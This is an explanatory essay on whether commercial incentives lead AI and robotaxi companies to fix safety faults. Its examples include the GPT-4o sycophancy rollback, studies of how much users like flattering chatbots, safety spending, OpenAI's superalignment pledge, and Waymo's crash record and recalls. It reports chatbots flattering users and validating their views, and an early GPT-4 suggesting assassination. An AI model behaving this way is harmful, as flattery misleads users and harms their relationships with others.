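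Before release, the update's results on standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about a day.

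OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update shows that a company will remove flattery once it is bad enough. But the trial casts some doubt on the incentive premise, because OpenAI released the update on the basis of users' approval.

Researchers have since run experiments on how much users like flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments, and the version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third. In two of the three, about 1,600 people imagined themselves in a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

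People rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the live conversations, they also rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use the flattering chatbot again. They were 25 percent more sure that they had been in the right and 10 percent less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 percent of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had been flattered, so some of the harm falls on a person who never used the chatbot.

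However, these experiments compared flattery with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues told the critical chatbot in the live study to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and no group talked to a neutral chatbot. People who prefer approval to condemnation may still like balanced advice more than either.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels and in random order, and then chose one to continue with. They chose the flattering one 54.6 percent of the time, compared with a third under an even split. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective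 advice.

In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). Few users would trace such a small and gradual drop to a chatbot, so the developer is unlikely to lose many customers over it.

But users do not want unlimited flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how to invest some money or how much to give a stranger. Before some decisions, people talked to an ordinary chatbot, and before others to one instructed to be more sycophantic. In the average conversation, 62 percent of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported what the person was already inclined to do, compared with 77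 percent for the more sycophantic one.

People rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a 5-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, and the last could easily be due to chance, but they are evidence against the idea that more flattery always sells better.

The study also gives some reason to worry less about the harm. People who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to the ordinary chatbot, although 82 percent of 249 experts had predicted they would move apart. The more sycophantic chatbot had almost no effect either way. Conlon and Schwardmann think people got useful information from the chatbot and allowed for its bias. They accept that flattery may do more harm in matters closer to a person's identity, and a quarrel with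 a friend is more personal than most of the study's thirty decisions.

Users may like a chatbot less when its developer makes it less sycophantic. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared the default version of a small OpenAI model with versions told to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. In a test that put the model under repeated pressure to change its answers, the objective version was right 82 percent of the time, the default 60 percent and the strongly sycophantic one 9 percent. In two further studies, about 400 people in total discussed policy questions with one of the versions or got its feedback on their e-mails. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate either sycophantic version significantly above the default. Each of these studies had only about 50 people per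 version, so it could have missed small differences.

A developer therefore seems to gain little by adding flattery, and may lose approval by removing it. When Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models from 17 companies, all of them raised more considerations for the user's inclination than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. The market appears to have settled at a level of sycophancy that users like. Companies have an incentive to reduce flattery so heavy that it puts people off, but not the ordinary amount. That could change if a developer finds a way of disagreeing that users enjoy. Naveed and Fain tried only one set of instructions for an objective chatbot, so users might like a different version better.

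### Rewards that come too late

Companies neglect some cancer research, even though patients want effective treatments and no one benefits from the disease. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) studied clinical trials of cancer treatments from 1973 to 2011. To get a cancer drug approved in the United States, a company must usually show that the drug helps patients live longer. Showing this takes much less time with patients close to death than with patients with early-stage cancer.

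For example, a private firm, Cougar Biotechnology, paid for a 3-year trial for prostate cancer that had spread, while the government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial for prostate cancer that had not spread.

A long trial reduces a drug's value to the company in two ways. The revenue arrives later, which makes it worth less today, and the company has fewer years of protected sales, because a patent lasts 20 years from filing and companies usually file before the trials. Suppose a drug earns $1 billion a year while under patent, and its trial starts on the day the company files. A 3-year trial leaves 17 years of protected sales, and an 18-year trial leaves two. If the company discounts future money at 10 percent a year, those sales are worth $6.0 billion today with the 3-year trial and $0.3 billion with the 18-year trial.

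Changing patent law would close only part of this gap. If the slower drug also got 17 years of protected sales, it would be worth $1.4 billion, still less than a quarter of the faster drug's value. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds Underinvestment in Long-Term Cancer Research* notes that the law already allows some extensions for time lost in development. Society also has reasons to prefer quick results, because patients benefit sooner, but Budish and colleagues worry that companies are more impatient than society should be.

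The pattern of trials fits this explanation. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, about 10 percent of whom survive for five years. Just over 6,000 were open to patients with localized cancers, about 70 percent of whom survive that long. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers had fewer trials because scientists had fewer good ideas for treating them. They looked at cancers for which regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that predicts survival. In leukaemia and lymphoma, companies can use blood cell counts instead of waiting for deaths. Among these cancers, patients who were likely to live longer did not have fewer trials. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) describes a similar pattern in survival between 1973 and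 2003. Survival improved for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers, while for other cancers the gains were concentrated among the deadliest.

Private funders also avoided slow trials more than public funders did, and differences in scientific opportunity alone would not explain that gap. All six approved drugs for preventing cancer had relied on surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

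Budish and colleagues roughly estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life to these delays, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year. They could not tell how much of the loss was due to patents and how much to corporate impatience.

More surrogate endpoints would help, but somebody has to pay for the research that shows they are reliable. Heidi Williams told The ASCO Post that no single firm wants to fund that research, because every other firm would then use the result. A reliable safety test for AI systems could have the same problem, since competitors could use a test that one company had paid to develop.

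### When markets punish unsafe products

Faults sometimes cost companies a great deal of money. In February 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value after an advertisement for its Bard chatbot included a factual error. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that safety and commercial success can go together. They give the example of driverless cars, where the cautious Waymo outlasted rivals with worse safety records. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis of one such rival, Cruise, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

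But Narayanan and Kapoor do not think the market is always enough. They say races to the bottom on safety have been common, citing steamboats, mining and meatpacking among other examples. Customers and workers in these industries could not easily judge the danger, and companies left other people to bear the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor say such races end once regulation makes companies bear the cost themselves.

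Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, raises the share s in the formula above. In August 2025, for example, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had validated his self-destructive thoughts. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving negligence. Mark Zuckerberg's point that AI companies face significant liability therefore adds to his argument about what customers want.

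However, liability works only if victims can show what harmed them and the company can afford to pay. Steven Shavell analysed the second condition in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, which is an expected harm of $1 billion a year. A company worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year. It would refuse to pay $100 million a year to remove the danger, although the benefit to society would be ten times the cost.

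Regulation can require a precaution before anybody is hurt, regardless of how much the company could pay afterwards. But regulators need a way to measure the fault. Cheng and colleagues think market forces alone are unlikely to deal with the effects of sycophancy, and suggest that regulators could require companies to test models for it before release.

### Safety that costs money and safety that pays

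An alignment tax is what a company gives up, in money, time or performance, to make an AI system safer. An alignment windfall is a safety measure that also increases the company's profits. One test is whether the company expects to be better or worse off over the next 3 to 12 months. The period matters because a measure that loses money this year may pay for itself within ten years.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's ratings, has mostly benefited the companies that use it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3.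 One small drawback was that scores fell on some standard language tests, though the researchers found a way to reduce the loss.

Companies could hardly have sold some models without such training. Nathan Labenz, a volunteer who tested an early version of GPT-4 that was trained only to be helpful, called it "totally amoral". The model once suggested targeted assassination as the best way to slow down AI. But such training rewards what people like, so it can also produce sycophancy, as OpenAI discovered.

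Other measures are mostly a burden on the company, with little commercial return. Training an image-recognition system to resist pictures designed to fool it often makes it less accurate on ordinary ones. Looking for faults that customers can't see costs money and wins few sales.

Companies have good reason to adopt windfalls on their own, provided they know about them. But many start-ups plan only a month or two ahead, and a company that finds a profitable safety measure may keep it secret from competitors. Taxes are harder, because a company that adopts one can lose business to a rival that doesn't. Regulation can solve this by requiring every company to adopt them. Public concern can also turn a tax into a windfall. Volvo, for example, spent decades advertising its crumple zones and airbags, and its reputation for safety helped it sell cars.

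### How much of the money goes to safety

Even when a fix would be profitable, a company may have better uses for its money. Figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) imply that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026. Much of this goes to data centres and chips for AI, but the total also covers other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

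There is no equally good figure for safety research. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on related subjects such as policy. If each cost $1 million a year, including computing, the total would be $1.1 billion, or 0.15 percent of the four companies' capital spending.

The $1 million is a guess, and it is probably too high for many charities and too low for researchers who use a lot of computing. The count also leaves out many engineers who make products more reliable as part of their ordinary work. Safety's share is larger when measured by publications. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 1 to 3 percent of scientific publications on AI concerned safety. Even if $1.1 billion is ten times too low, spending on safety research would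 equal only about 1.5 percent of the capital spending.

A small share may be enough, because data centres are expensive and mostly serve customers or train new models, while some safety research needs only a few people and a modest number of chips. Comparing safety spending with total research budgets would be fairer, but companies rarely say how much of those budgets goes to safety. Still, the figures suggest that doubling safety research would be cheap for these companies, if they could find enough qualified people.

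Research also has to affect what the company releases. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had researchers working on problems related to sycophancy, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company tested for hallucinations and deception, but mainly to track progress rather than to decide whether to release a model. After withdrawing the update, it promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release.

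### OpenAI's computing pledge

OpenAI made an unusually specific promise in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* pledged 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years to aligning AI systems much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike led a new team to do the work.

Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) that the team had never received close to 20 percent, according to people familiar with its work. OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips.

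That summer Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a group of US senators that the company had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. The original announcement had mentioned only the alignment of superintelligence. The broader pledge is much easier to meet, because routine product testing and filters for harmful content can count toward it. Outsiders cannot check either version without figures for how much computing each kind of work received.

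The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2 percent of the new total.

### Safety that improves with capability

Supporters of the argument from spending can reply that money spent on general AI research also improves safety. A model that knows more and reasons better should make fewer mistakes, even if its developer never works specifically on reducing them. In that case, much of the industry's spending would count as spending on the problem.

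Ren and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*. They gave each of dozens of models a single capability score, based on its results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills, and checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety tests.

More capable models knew more about ethics, did better on a test of common misconceptions, and gave answers that people preferred. Capability correlated much more weakly with scores for social bias and for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. More capable models also tended to be more sycophantic and to know more that could help someone make weapons.

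Whether a model's calibration appears to improve can depend on the test. A model is well calibrated if it is right 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent confident, and likewise at other levels of confidence. The Brier score, a common measure, depends on both calibration and correct answers, and it improves strongly with capability. Measures of calibration alone have a much weaker relationship with capability. A developer could therefore report better Brier scores even if its model were no better calibrated.

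More recent results also suggest that capability alone won't remove sycophancy. Models improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant change in how one-sided the models' advice was. They also tested three models at the lowest and highest reasoning settings available and found little difference.

None of these comparisons can show what caused a safety score to change, because newer models usually get more safety training as well as more computing power. Rinehart described a fall in misaligned behaviour during 2025, when models were becoming more capable but developers were also working directly on such behaviour. If that direct work caused the improvement, only the money spent on it should count towards the allocation premise.

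## Autonomous driving: a late and partial solution

A company that runs driverless taxis, or robotaxis, has a strong reason to make them safe, because it can't do without paid drivers until its cars drive at least as well as they do. Most of its research goes toward that goal. The incentive and allocation premises therefore hold much better here than for flattery in chatbots. People doubted whether the problem was tractable, and as one company after another gave up, many concluded that it was too hard.

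By late 2026 that view was no longer reasonable. Waymo, which began as a Google project, was running robotaxis in 15 American cities, and they had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But the service came years later than the industry had forecast, several well-funded rivals had failed, and the cars still couldn't drive in many places and conditions.

### Forecasts and results

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009. The team first set out to drive ten 100-mile routes in California without the person at the wheel intervening, and did so in about a year and a half. After this quick start, a public service seemed near, and executives at several companies began to give dates for launching one.

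| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to use driverless cars within five years | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | A ride-hailing car with no steering wheel by 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the deadline |
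| General Motors, 2017 | A robotaxi service in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began driverless rides for the public in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla started a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

Brin and General Motors were each about three years too early. Brin's forecast was closer if cars with safety drivers count, because Waymo began giving volunteers rides in them in Phoenix in 2017. Musk's second forecast was five years too early about the start of any service, and much further off about the number of cars.

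Waymo took eleven years to open in its first city and four more to reach four cities. Its second city was San Francisco, in 2022, followed by Los Angeles in 2023 and a limited service in Austin in 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). About two years later, in September 2026, Compton (2026) counted 14 cities in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened. Projecting the pace of 2020 to 2024 forward would have been too pessimistic.

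Even so, Waymo has kept making forecasts it struggles to meet. In February 2026, when it served six metropolitan areas, it said it would expand into more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo. By the end of October it had added about nine, all in the United States, according to figures in Hong (2026), *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*.

### The $100 billion and the companies that gave up

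Writers often say that companies have invested $100 billion in driverless cars. In *The Second Worst $100B Investment in The History of AI*, published in March 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the "over $100 billion" spent on them the worst investment the AI field had ever made, but he gave no source for the sum. The figure was already in circulation by October 2022, when Bloomberg Businessweek published *Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere*. Commentators usually credit the estimate to the consulting firm McKinsey.

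The figure is a rough, several-year-old total for the industry, and it probably includes money for sensors, trucks and driver-assistance features as well as robotaxis. It gives the right order of magnitude but is unsuitable for calculating what a robotaxi service costs to develop.

The losses of individual companies are easier to establish. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In December 2020, Uber agreed to hand its self-driving unit to the startup Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

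Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen funded, closed in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off". Ford moved engineers to driver assistance, which it could sell sooner.

General Motors spent the most of the three. It bought Cruise in 2016, and outside investors, including Honda and Microsoft, later valued Cruise at about $30 billion. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money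 it would still need to expand.

Other large companies left too. Lyft sold its self-driving unit to Toyota in 2021, and Apple ended its car project in 2024. Waymo itself gave up on driverless trucks in 2023 to concentrate on taxis.

### The march of nines

A good demonstration of a self-driving vehicle can come long before a product. In 1986, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University showed a truck that drove itself. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, described a later example in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He recalled that an early Waymo drove him around Palo Alto perfectly in about 2014, and that he thought the technology was very close.

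Karpathy calls what comes after the demonstration a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, and one that works 99 percent of the time has two. Each extra nine cuts failures to a tenth, and Karpathy thinks each takes about the same amount of work. He guessed that Tesla had got through two or three nines in his five years there and had more to go.

If each nine of reliability takes one unit of work, five nines take 5 units. But later nines may take more work, because the remaining failures are rarer and stranger. If each nine takes twice as much work as the one before, five nines take 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 units.

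| Nines | Reliability | Total work at constant cost | Total work at doubling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 99% | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 4 | 15 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 5 | 31 |

A company that has reached three nines has done 60 percent of the work for five if each nine takes the same amount of work, but only 23 percent if each takes twice as much as the one before. If the first nine took a year and the company kept working at the same rate, it would need another 2 years in the first case and another 24 in the second.

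The company may not be able to tell from its own history which case it is in, because budgets grow. A company that doubles its effort every year gains one nine a year even if each nine takes twice as much effort as the last. This is very nearly the pattern of logarithmic returns, with nines as the measure of progress. Its engineers would see steady progress until the budget stopped doubling, and then progress would slow sharply. Karpathy's view that each nine takes the same effort is an impression from one company, and he gave no measurements for it.

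The number of nines also means little unless "failure" is defined. A car with five nines of reliability per mile fails once in 100,000 miles. If every failure injured someone, the car would have 10 injury crashes per million miles, more than twice the 3.77 that Waymo estimates for human drivers in the areas where its cars operate.

Rare events matter more as a fleet grows. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, has pointed out that an event a person meets once in a lifetime of driving will happen to Waymo's cars every week or month. A larger fleet gives engineers more examples to learn from, but each kind of mistake also happens more often until they fix it.

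### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Even if each nine costs the same to engineer, each costs more to prove than the last. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If something has not happened in n miles, one can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below 3/n per mile. This is because, when deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn equals ln 20, or about 3.

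American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that a driverless car has a lower rate, a company would have to drive, without a single death:

n = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They found that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate of 1.09 to within 20 percent, rather than only showing that it is below some limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

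Demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many test miles. A company needs to drive 3 million miles without a failure to show that its cars fail less than once per million miles, and 30 million to show less than one failure per 10 million. This takes a lot of money and time, which is one reason a company may have a safe car for years before anybody can be sure that it is safe.

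Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the RAND figure. That does not settle the question of deaths, because the rule of three assumes there have been none. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not to blame, but crash statistics for human drivers also include blameless cars. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to test deaths separately. The RAND figure also covers freeways, where Waymo has driven little.

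Less severe crashes are common enough that their rates can be compared much sooner. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would be enough to show that Waymo's rate is lower.

Companies also test cars in simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But these results depend on how realistic the simulation is and on the other drivers behaving as they did in the original crashes.

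### The safety record

The best independent evidence is a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. It compared driverless Waymos with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The main difficulty was uneven reporting. Robotaxi companies had to tell the government about very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, but people fail to report about half of their crashes to the police.

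The researchers therefore removed hundreds of duplicate records, along with incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without an actual crash. That left 736 crashes for all companies. They then judged, case by case, whether a reasonable person would have called the police. A deployed airbag was enough, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was not. Of the 736 crashes, 22 percent met this standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver.

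By this measure, Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million miles was 68 percent below that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. Waymo had 76 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles and 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin it had 4 percent more, but it had driven few miles there.

IIHS president David Harkey concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers", but he thought federal data are too poor to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. The study relies on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report, and its data end in 2024.

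Waymo's own analysis covers five times as many miles and is more recent. Over the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, Waymo reports the following reductions compared with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
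| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | 56 |

Over the same distance, the first row implies about 58 serious crashes for human drivers and about three for Waymo. The Waymo counts include every crash its cars were in, whoever caused it. The human rates come from police records and mileage in the same counties, and Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human rate for crashes with any injury to account for unreported ones. It doesn't do this for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, so the true gap there may be larger.

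Waymo has an interest in a good result, but it publishes the underlying data, its methods have been peer reviewed, and its figure of 82 percent for injury crashes is almost the same as the 81 percent IIHS found. Both analyses depend on Waymo to report its mileage correctly.

Airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did, and airbags go off whether or not anybody is inside, which suggests that injuries didn't fall just because Waymos often drive empty. A stronger objection is that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The figures therefore show that replacing typical drivers with Waymos would reduce injuries, but not that a Waymo is safer than a sober and attentive driver. They also leave out freeways, and the five cities have almost no snow.

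### Floods, roadworks and school buses

Despite this record, Waymo recalled its software several times in 2025 and 2026 because of faults in situations that human drivers normally find easy. In such a recall, the company usually updates its own cars, supervised by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator.

The first recall of 2026 described here concerned flooded roads. On April 20 an empty Waymo detected water on a flooded road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, slowed down and drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA recorded that Waymo had no final remedy when it filed the recall, so it updated its maps and placed tighter limits on driving in bad weather. Despite these limits, flash floods caught several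 cars in Atlanta in May and Waymo paused the service there, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

Freeway roadworks caused a longer interruption, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On April 11 and 19, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned about and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where work was going on. The software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

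Waymo stopped freeway driving again the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on June 16 and resumed some freeway operations on June 25. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that freeway rides for passengers returned on July 29, starting in Phoenix. The public had been without them for about ten weeks, only half a year after Waymo first offered them.

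School buses have been harder. American drivers must stop for a bus flashing its red lights. Waymos stopped, but sometimes set off again before the lights went out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo updated the software on November 17, 2025, and said it believed the cars now handled these situations better than people do. Austin's school district then reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

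A year later, in November 2026, the regulator began to examine whether the fix had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after Waymo said every car had it, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported. Waymo drove many more miles after the update than before it, so a larger number of violations doesn't prove that the rate stayed the same. But the cars were still passing school buses illegally, and the company had believed they weren't. The detection premise can therefore fail even for a company with cameras on every car and a strong motive to look.

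These mistakes are consistent with the crash figures because most of them hurt nobody, and a car can break an important traffic rule hundreds of times before it causes an injury.

### Where the cars can drive and what they cost

Engineers classify cars like Waymo's as Level 4, which means they drive without supervision but only under certain conditions. No one has built a Level 5 car, which could drive anywhere and in any weather that a person could.

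Waymo decides street by street where its cars go. Its service area in Las Vegas was 24 square miles in October 2026, according to Waymo, and that month it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five other cities. It expects to carry its first passengers in Toronto, where winters are snowy, in 2028.

The cars also still need human help. When a Waymo can't determine how to proceed, it can send a request to an employee at a remote centre, who provides information about the scene or suggests a path. The company's California filings for the third quarter of 2026 list 161,824 stops for remote help, or about 4 for every 100 rides, according to Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The rate was 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same as in the previous quarter.

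These figures show how much the count of nines depends on the definition of failure. A Waymo fails about once in 200 miles if stopping for help counts as a failure, which gives it a little over two nines per mile. If only a crash with a serious injury counts, it fails about once in 90 million miles and has nearly eight. The first figure is useful to an investor who wants to know how many employees a fleet needs, and the second to a city that wants fewer injuries.

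Waymo still spends far more than it earns. Hong reported that its division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Alphabet doesn't separate Waymo's results from those of the division's other businesses, but the division's revenue comes mainly from robotaxis and internet services. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October.

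Data on how the cars are used give mixed evidence on whether the business will be profitable. Waymo completed a record 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, 50 percent more than a year before. But its cars drove 47.9 percent of their miles there without a passenger that quarter, up from 41.1 percent in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was using the cars to prepare for new areas. If Waymo was preparing, the share should fall once those areas open.

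### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

Tesla tried a cheaper approach, with cameras instead of Waymo's laser scanners. If it works, Tesla could expand much faster, and Karpathy expects that it will. By July 2026 the company had reported 380,000 miles with no employee in the car and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). In early September it announced that it had passed a million (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

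This is real driverless service, but too little driving to show that the cars are safe. Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have about 1.2 in 380,000 miles, and none about 29 percent of the time. A clean record over that distance is therefore weak evidence of safety, even if "notable" covers every injury.

Tesla launched the Cybercab, a car designed as a robotaxi, in September 2026. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports eight crashes in the first two months. Four happened in driverless service at about 5 miles an hour or less, and the two with reported injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Without the Cybercab's mileage, we can't tell whether eight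 crashes is a high number.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, opened its first public service in Las Vegas in September 2025 with a vehicle that has no steering wheel. Zoox does not publish its mileage, so its crash rate is unknown.

In China, Baidu's Apollo Go was already giving more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, a volume comparable to Waymo's. Pony.ai, a smaller Chinese company, said the following month that each of its newest cars in Guangzhou was earning more than it cost to run. That excludes research costs, but it suggests that robotaxis may pay for themselves where cars and labour are cheap. Neither company publishes safety data as detailed as Waymo's. Still, their services make it less likely that Waymo's success depends on something only Google could do.

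### The sceptics' case

Marcus argued in 2024 that an endless supply of unusual situations had crippled driverless cars. He wrote that Waymo ran in a few extremely well-mapped cities with mostly good weather, and that it was unclear whether its approach would work elsewhere. He thought most investors had lost money but allowed that "there may be a payoff someday".

He described the difficulty well. The floods, the traffic cones and the school buses are the kind of unusual situation he meant. They slowed Waymo down, but it has since expanded to 15 cities and gave 15 million rides in 2025 alone. He also wrote that Tesla always needs a human in the loop, which was true then but is no longer true of its whole fleet. He is still right that the industry has not earned back its investment.

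By late 2025 sceptics were also arguing that Waymo's fleet was suspiciously small. It had about 2,000 cars, although agreements signed in 2018 allowed it to buy up to 82,000, and sceptics thought it would have built more if the technology worked. But a cautious company that was still losing money on its rides would also be expected to keep its fleet small, so the fleet's size was never strong evidence that the cars couldn't drive. The fleet has since grown to nearly 4,000, and Claims Journal carried reports in October 2026 that Waymo plans to increase it to 20,000.

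Alphabet's sale of Waymo shares to outsiders is weak evidence of whether the technology works. Another argument was that Alphabet would not sell the shares if it expected enormous profits, but the buyers had to believe in those profits too, and in 2026 they valued Waymo at $126 billion.

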